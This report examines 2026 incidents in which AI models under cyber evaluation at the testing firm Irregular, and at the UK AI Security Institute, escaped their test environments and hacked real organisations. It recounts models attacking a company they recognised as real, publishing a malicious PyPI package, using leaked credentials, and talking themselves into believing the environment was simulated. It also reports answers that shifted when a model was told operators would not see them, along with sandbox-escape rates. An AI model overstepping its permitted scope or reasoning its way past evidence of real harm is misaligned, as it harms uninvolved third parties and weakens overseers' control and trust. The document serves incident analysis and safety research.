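# Security risks of running AI agent evaluations at outside testing firms

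## Why do AI developers test models on other firms' machines, and what do they depend on?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can hack computer systems. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run these evaluations before releasing a new model to learn whether it could break into a company's network alone or help an attacker do so. They usually test the model as an agent, which works through a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. They give some of this work to external evaluators, private or public organisations that often test the models on computers the developer does not operate.

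In July and August 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a notice from OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had reached the open internet from a test environment at the security firm Irregular and broken into real systems. By November, Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described a separate case in which agents acted against real people and organisations over an internet connection that the institute had deliberately opened.

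### What a cyber evaluation measures

A common form is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking exercise in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. The agent gets a fictional scenario and an objective but no prescribed method. Scoring is simple because the agent either returns the right text or doesn't. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for hacking exercises, where the agent may have to get through several connected systems to reach the flag. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, and has since added harder benchmarks that measure whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

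Developers test a model before release because they do not yet know what it can do, and the results shape the safeguards released with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with waiting until after release. The public would already have access to any dangerous capability the test found. Testers would also be using the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities and whose rate limits (caps on how many requests a user may send) can prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

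For hacking, the guardrails are mainly classifiers, programs that screen a model's activity and block harmful uses. If a run fails with classifiers on, evaluators can't tell whether the model could not find the weakness or a classifier stopped it partway. They therefore commonly test under "reduced safeguards", with the cyber classifiers off, which is standard for cyber evaluations according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The model keeps its safety training and may still refuse a request. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the refusals too.

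Either way, the developer has deliberately removed a barrier, and something else must replace it. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Containment depends on the machines and network around the model, which at an external evaluator usually belong to another organisation.

### Who the outside testers are

According to CTech, an Israeli business news site, Irregular is a private Israeli company founded in 2023 and formerly named Pattern Labs. CTech reports that it raised $80 million in two rounds a few weeks apart, the first of which was $30 million from the investor Sequoia. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* presents its main product as a platform for controlled simulations in which a model is either the attacker or the target. Irregular says that OpenAI cites the company's evaluations in the system cards (published accounts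 of a model's tests and risks) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, that Google DeepMind researchers have used its platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, and that the UK government works with it to vet models' cyber capabilities.

The security company Irregular has built its business around a few AI developers. Its co-founder Dan Lahav gave his reasons in *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. He said the developers run into each new security problem first, so a firm that works closely with them can see what ordinary businesses will need six, twelve or twenty-four months later. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical pre-release test runs thousands of simulations or more, covers at least the model due for release and a baseline model for comparison, and has a turnaround of roughly 48 to 72 hours.

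Governments have their own evaluators. AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives its newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR also evaluate models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

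Outside testers all depend on the access a developer grants, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as a matter of developer discretion. The paper adds that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors, so the public cannot always tell who tested what. Access can also depend on the tester's country. The Indian Express reported that AISI, in a letter published in September 2026, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model.

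Developers do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic gives two reasons for also using outside partners: they offer more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and they provide an independent assessment. Charnock and colleagues say that outside reviewers bring other methods and can expose blind spots in the developer's own tests, which lowers the chance of a false negative, a dangerous capability that nobody detects. They add that governments and customers have more reason to trust a finding that the developer could not select from its best runs. Developers also go outside for specialist skills, some of which have no commercial substitute. AISI has argued that state evaluators can contribute national security information and expertise.

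Some outside testers are more independent than others, though. Irregular refers to the developers whose models it tests as its customers. This is an ordinary commercial relationship, and it makes Irregular less independent than a government institute or a grant-funded non-profit can be. Varied scenarios and specialist skill are reasons to use outside testers regardless of their independence, and they are probably the stronger reasons to use a private firm.

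### One run from start to finish

Irregular has described an evaluation that tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database, the live database that a business runs on. The agent has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, gather information about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers build the simulated company, invent its name and give its machines addresses on an internal network.

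To start a run, the evaluator needs access to the model, which the developer supplies. Often the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator exchanges text with it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access when the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, while white-box access gives the evaluator full access to them and the ability to retrain the model. The developer also controls the safeguards but can delegate that control. For example, AISI can disable the classifiers because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner.

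Developers also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools, carries out its commands and records what it does. The evaluator usually supplies it as part of the environment. The harness also passes the model a prompt, but who controls the prompt varies. Anthropic refers to "our evaluation prompt" in tests where its partner chose the fictional target, while AISI sets the tasks on its own ranges. A good prompt states the scope, meaning the systems an agent may touch in a test and the actions it may take. It may also describe the environment, for example by saying that the agent has no internet access. Such a statement does not block access, and if its writer works for the developer, it describes machines that somebody else configured.

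The model issues a command, such as a scan of the local network. The harness runs it on a machine in the sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it from other systems, and returns the output to the model, which then issues another command. Irregular's most elaborate scenarios can take hundreds of these turns. The evaluator normally controls the sandbox. AISI builds its own from virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers), which separate the agents from the rest of the institute's infrastructure.

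How far a command can reach depends on the network. Egress control limits where traffic leaving an environment can go, and the evaluator sets it on its own machines. Isolation from the evaluator's other systems and isolation from the internet are separate settings, so a sandbox can be cut off from those systems and still have internet access. AISI's sandbox was set up this way when the institute allowed internet access for its cyber tests.

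A developer has far more control over containment on its own premises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the layers around the company's internal research systems: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that isolate the work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also tests these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. It could not test an outside firm's network this way without that firm's cooperation.

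The transcript records the run as it happens, including the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results. Developers can hold transcripts of tests on a partner's machines, as Anthropic did for the runs it later reviewed. Network logs show what traffic left the environment, and whoever runs the network would normally keep them. After the run, the evaluator scores it and reports the results, which the developer considers in its decision about releasing the model.

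Two organisations each hold some of the controls over a single run, and neither necessarily sees all of them. A written division of security duties between the parties to a service is usually called shared responsibility. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. These matters cover nearly every step of a run, and the two parties can misunderstand each other on any of them. The planned review doesn't prove that OpenAI had left them vague before.

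### What the developer depends on

The developer depends first on the agent being unable to harm outsiders. Anthropic runs these evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protects Anthropic and its customers. To protect third parties whose websites the agent can reach, the developer relies on the evaluator's egress control. If that control fails while the classifiers are off, the main remaining safeguards are the model's own training and whoever is watching the run. Watching is hard at this volume because a thousand runs of 200 turns each would produce 200,000 commands, and Irregular's usual turnaround is two or three days. A developer in this position needs configuration assurance, which is evidence, obtained by checking the environment directly, that it matches what the parties agreed.

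A developer also depends on access to its model not leaking. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist a real cyberattack. Someone with grey-box access could work out parts of the model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator with several developers as clients might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think familiar precautions, such as temporary accounts that disable themselves, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements, can contain most of the risk.

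Outsiders can also steal access from an honest evaluator. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes no sensitive information leaked. Losing a key to an unreleased model with its classifiers off would be much more serious.

The results also have to be valid. A broken target can make a capable model look weak, and an unplanned route to the flag can make a weak model look capable, or at least leave the score measuring a different skill from the one the evaluator intended. Developers depend on evaluators to avoid these errors, but evaluators can only be as thorough as developers allow. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more time lets evaluators adapt, debug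 and repeat their tests, which reduces errors in both directions. A developer that wants a result within days accepts a higher chance of a wrong one and leaves the evaluator less time to check the environment.

Finally, the developer needs records that remain available after the test. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary on procurement, considers an evaluator that discovers three months later that it had configured a harness wrongly. According to the commentary, it is often difficult for the evaluator to tell a customer whether that customer's runs used the faulty version, because logs have expired, different teams ran the test and manage the harness, or someone changed a setting without noting which jobs used it. The commentary proposes keeping a run record, a dated record of the environment version, network policy, targets and safeguard settings used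 in a run. Since most of the information in a run record comes from the evaluator, a customer may also want an audit right, a contractual right to inspect another party's systems, records or controls.

Transcripts alone are a poor substitute for a record of each run's network policy. To find which of its past cyber runs had been online, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but missed others from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and looked for traces such as public network addresses. A record of the policy actually in force on the machines could have turned much of that search into a look-up, but a record of the intended policy would have listed the same runs as offline.

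## What happened when Claude models were tested in Irregular's environment?

By searching transcripts, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Each involved a different model, and all four happened in capture-the-flag challenges that Irregular had built. According to Anthropic's September assessment, one instance of Claude worked alone in each run for roughly 10 to 34 hours with its cyber classifiers off, and the prompt incorrectly stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic's July report attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open.

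The prompts also gave the model a goal but no limits on where it could look for the flag. Irregular says that in the scenario Opus 4.7 attempted, the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both accounts can be true, because giving the model those addresses doesn't forbid it from searching other machines.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

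Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application to find the name of a particular user. It worked in a container (a sealed-off software environment on a larger machine) that had direct internet access. Irregular says its engineers normally check invented company names against existing companies and websites, but this time they missed a little-known real domain.

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target and never found the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application was live on the internet. The model described the site as real in its reasoning but attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted a user account and copied chat histories. The attack ended when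 the company's servers stopped responding.

Three other runs of the same evaluation went much the same way. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had identified. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but that never made it stop. It also found accounts on the site with names like "ctf", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created.

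### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a different made-up company. By its 30th action it had found credentials inside the environment that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI had no package with that name, so the model decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic does not know whether the challenge's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible that they did.

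The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. This required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package around its 1,400th action, then released two more versions.

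Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic now believes all of them belonged to security vendors that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while doing this, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic first reported about 90 minutes in its September assessment and corrected the figure a day later. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

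Early on, the model had considered that the environment might be real. It noted in its reasoning that PyPI's bot defences looked like those on the real internet, and that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be wrong. One action later, it had convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's July report gives two of its reasons. The model did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

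### The research model whose target disappeared

The third incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model reached its targets through a gateway. The targets had unrestricted internet access, so the model could get online by sending its traffic through them. It worked on the challenge as intended for about 470 actions. Then its target went offline because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours.

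While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet and began testing whether it was real. It used roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, to work through the question. Websites had genuine security certificates, which suggested the internet was real, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

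The model then scanned the network around its old target, roughly 9,000 hosts by Anthropic's July count, and mistook machines belonging to unrelated organisations for other contestants' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, compromising a company's web application with well-known techniques. It downloaded files and planted a script for controlling the machine remotely. At its 1,238th action it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack, which did not happen in any of the other runs.

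### The early Opus 4.6 that tried to stop

The oldest incident, which Anthropic discovered last, happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on another challenge in the same Irregular environment when it accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine. This made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised the problem and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in what Anthropic calls "our evaluation harness", so this fault was Anthropic's. The model tried to give up seven more times.

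Between those attempts, the model tried other permitted ways to reach the target, then found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use. The route led to a third party's machine, which the model believed was part of the exercise. There it found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings to make the machine easier to get into. It also read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

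Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the Mythos 5 one, largely because the model kept trying to quit. It has analysed this run in less depth. Its limited review found that the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack the third party, and that only about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that a machine might not be part of the exercise.

### How the counts fit together

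The July report counts three incidents and six runs because the Opus 4.7 incident comprised four runs. The January run brings the totals to four incidents and seven runs, and moves the earliest known incident back from April to January. In July, Anthropic counted three affected organisations, including only those whose infrastructure Claude had entered. Of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package, that count therefore reflected only the one whose owner then suffered a break-in. The January incident adds another affected party. These totals exclude the AISI incident, which involved Mythos 5 but a different test environment.

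### How much was the environment's fault?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure means a model behaves in ways its developer doesn't want, even though it has the skill and information to do better. Anthropic reasoned that these models had bad information, because their prompts ruled out internet access, cyber ranges often contain realistic details, and a CTF challenge is by design an instruction to attack something. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. It did fault Mythos 5, because a human contestant who went to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

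By September Anthropic had changed its view of the models. It still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended, but it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Earlier system cards had described milder cases of both, but Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that either could be this severe.

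Irregular does not think the Opus 4.7 incident reveals anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the real company's site lacked several common security practices and most leading models could easily exploit it. That seems right about capabilities, but the question about behaviour remains open, because the site's weak security doesn't explain why the model attacked a company it had identified as real.

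### Replaying the transcripts

Much of the evidence for Anthropic's revised view comes from resampling. The researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen action and have the model continue it many times. They can first edit the transcript, for example by adding evidence that a website is real, and then compare how often the model still takes the harmful action. When a continuation runs longer than one step, another Claude model simulates the result of each command. A language model grades the outcomes.

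Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the method. The edits and invented results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. A model that picks up a transcript halfway inherits the actions already taken in it, so some of its misbehaviour may just continue those actions. People could not check every grade. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than any single percentage. This is sensible because a badly calibrated grader would affect both versions.

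Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than evidence that the company was real. With the transcript unedited, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company's domain belonged to a years-old business left this almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a notice on the company's own system that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The model had assumed that it had permission. When researchers interrupted the run to ask, it claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none.

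Evidence changed Mythos 5's actions much less. Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added signs. But when an explicit line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

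Anthropic also showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each command result from the run, one at a time and without context. They judged that 79% of the results likely came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reasoned this way in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the separate instances were answering a direct question. But the original model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so something about its situation had affected how it read them.

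Part of the explanation may be what Anthropic calls a momentum effect. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

A later analysis found a similar pattern in the AISI incident, so Irregular's environment is unlikely to be the only cause. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began that attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that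 it was dealing with real developers.

The research model's decision to stop was the most hopeful part of the July report, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted that run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It could still have stopped later, since it had many more chances ahead of it, though Anthropic is unsure whether those chances were independent of one another. The model never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, so its decision did depend on the evidence.

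Another experiment with the same model suggests that the test's design was partly responsible for its behavior. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay that started when the model found its target missing, it then quit within four turns. When replays started later, while it was deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Irregular's environment had removed the target, and nobody had given the model an easy way to report this. The early Opus 4.6 had a command for doing so, but the harness did not execute it.

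### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

To check whether Mythos 5's stated belief was sincere, Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model said in up to 88% of its answers that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by the model's 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package. Some of the later changes coincided with context compactions, in which the system condenses the earlier part of a long run so the model can continue. Compaction can lose detail, so the decline may have more than one cause.

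The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers when the researchers described its reply as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

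Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity using natural language autoencoders, tools that produce written descriptions of what a model is internally representing. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 19% of these the description contained a signal that the environment was real. These tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. These findings about the model's internal state are less certain than the practical finding for testers, that Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation were a poor guide to whether it had good reason to think so.

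### Rebuilding the scenarios

Replays always start after something has already gone wrong, so Anthropic also built new simulated scenarios to see how often models would get into trouble on their own. In these scenarios, an automated AI auditor plays the role of the environment. One was a misconfigured CTF challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Others were ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

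For the CTF scenario, Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. It reported rates out of 150 runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF scenario | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
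| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but the CTF figures don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored lower than the two newer models, even though versions of both had caused real incidents. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier, which is how Anthropic describes it elsewhere in the assessment. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although the company's figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

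The percentages are not reliable estimates of real-world risk. The auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in actual use. A more serious problem is that models that decided they were in a simulation were correct. In every severely harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. An AI did write the auditor's messages, so if they read that way, some of those conclusions were reasonable.

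Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of the rebuilt CTF challenge, even though the challenge had a stated scope. This bears on Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A scope statement is easy to add, and it might well have been enough for Opus 4.7, which stopped whenever the operator prohibited access. But it looks like weak protection against Mythos 5, especially if a run lasts many hours and the statement is never repeated.

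Anthropic later ran a larger set of tests called Siren. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers built 26 sandboxes with deliberate flaws, gave the models routine maintenance tasks and left credentials or files within reach outside the sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while four newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Adding a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules reduced escapes by 68% to 96%, but Mythos 5 still escaped in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

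Mythos 5.1 had made no escape attempts in the September scenarios. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that such rates depend heavily on the set-up. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) counts any use of outside credentials or files in tests of a weakened sandbox and gives higher figures, 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. In Siren, the four newest models raised the possibility of being in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers can't tell whether this suspicion or training accounts for the newer models' caution.

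### Anthropic's part in the model's behaviour

As the developer, Anthropic is also partly responsible for faults in the model, and it accepts some of that responsibility. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early forms of exercises designed to teach a model appropriate boundaries. In one such exercise, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy and had little evidence that they helped, so it released the version trained without them. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, and employees found it much more usable.

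Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these exercises. It averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale for biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports the idea that the omission contributed to the biased reasoning, but Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

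Training may also have contributed, because much of it takes place in simulations. A model that assumes it is in a simulation will usually be right during training, but may carry the assumption into settings where it is wrong. Anthropic found a small number of training runs, about 0.025% for Mythos 5, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming that nothing was real. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't appear to have consistently rewarded it.

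### METR's investigation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and wrote the prompts. Its September conclusions were less favourable to its models than its July ones, which makes them more credible, but they rest mostly on transcripts and internal tools that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic did publish the Mythos 5 transcript. It also signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

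As of early December 2026, there was no sign that METR had published a report on the incidents. METR has released two other pieces of work about Anthropic that could be mistaken for one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR researchers assessed a separate internal report from August, relying on that document alone. METR's November report covers the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the incident investigation.

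According to The Decoder, METR thinks such investigations should ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them. To answer the first question, METR could check Anthropic's interpretation of Mythos 5's behaviour against the full set of transcripts. The second would require looking for a root cause that Anthropic says it could not find.

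## How did one firm's fault reach four developers?

Irregular also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google in the environment where the Claude incidents happened, and some of those models also got onto the internet and broke into real systems. Irregular learned of the open connection from Anthropic, then told the other three developers what had happened.

### How a shared environment spreads a fault

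An evaluator with several customers can build a scenario once, including its fictional company, machines and network rules, and then test each developer's model in it. A mistake in the network rules affects every model that runs there.

Irregular says it uses a single operating environment across multiple settings, and one configuration error in it let models reach the internet. The company says it runs models from various developers at the same time, sometimes hundreds of copies of each, and a few of them got online. Its clearest explanation appeared in September in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, an interview with its technology chief, Omer Nevo, although the newspaper attributes the passage to the chief executive, Dan Lahav.

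Anyone could have worked out that the developers shared a tester. OpenAI's system cards cited Irregular's work, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out in early August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. The shared fault was much harder to see, because a developer can search its own models' transcripts but not a competitor's, and an evaluator has to keep its customers' information separate. When Claude got online in January, nobody read the evidence in Anthropic's files, so Google had no warning before Gemini got online in May. Only Irregular was in a position to connect the cases, and according to Anthropic, it didn't know about the open connection either.

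The fault would have mattered less if the developers had had a working barrier of their own behind Irregular's. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work to harden its own systems, but this effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Any other layers of defence that OpenAI, Meta and Google had also failed to keep the models offline.

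### What the other three developers disclosed

OpenAI published its notice on August 4. Irregular had been running capture-the-flag evaluations that were supposed to be offline, and the models had been told they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited what OpenAI called a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data but had not finished its audit. OpenAI did not say which model was responsible.

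On August 5, Meta disclosed that its recently released model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular and had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta compared the case to those at other companies and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, but said little else. Irregular confirmed that the incident involved the same problem with the evaluation environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

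Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It had said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. The model was looking for data belonging to a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one run it guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others it searched the web for the target's name, found credentials in public code repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. Google told the affected companies and federal authorities, but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini.

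According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought it did not need to disclose the event because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws in return for a reward. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone. Stopping was better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Gemini had already guessed passwords and used other people's credentials. Because Google did not disclose the event, the public also did not know how far Irregular's fault had spread.

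### Who told whom

The companies' statements and the press reports give the following sequence for 2026.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Sabin |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped one of its own tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Anthropic |
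| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its transcripts in response and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google and, by its own account, all other relevant developers | Rediff |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its report | Anthropic |
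| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its notice | OpenAI |
| August 5 | Meta confirms its incident | Griffin and Metz |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes its own account | Irregular |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents | Sabin |

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Eight days after the disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident involving OpenAI. Irregular passed the warning on quickly once it had one. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents at other developers, so customer confidentiality did not stop the firm from sharing at least the outline of the problem.

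The January incident is less reassuring. Irregular says it reviewed all relevant logs after Anthropic's notice, but Anthropic found the January run itself, in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. Either Irregular's review had not found the run by then, or it had and Anthropic did not mention this.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's August 14 post focuses on the fictional company whose name matched an overlooked real domain. Internet access was on when it should have been off, so in what Irregular calls a handful of cases, models targeted the real domain. One model moved on to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on July 30. It mentions the short turnaround as background to how testing works. The firm disabled the evaluation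 and promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a white paper on running such tests securely.

Lahav later blamed human error and time pressure more directly. He told a conference that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests". According to Bloomberg, he called the fix very straightforward and said Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". Since the break-ins took place over several months, he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of them. Bloomberg noted that Lahav had given few technical details and had left them out of an 11,000-word essay he published in August.

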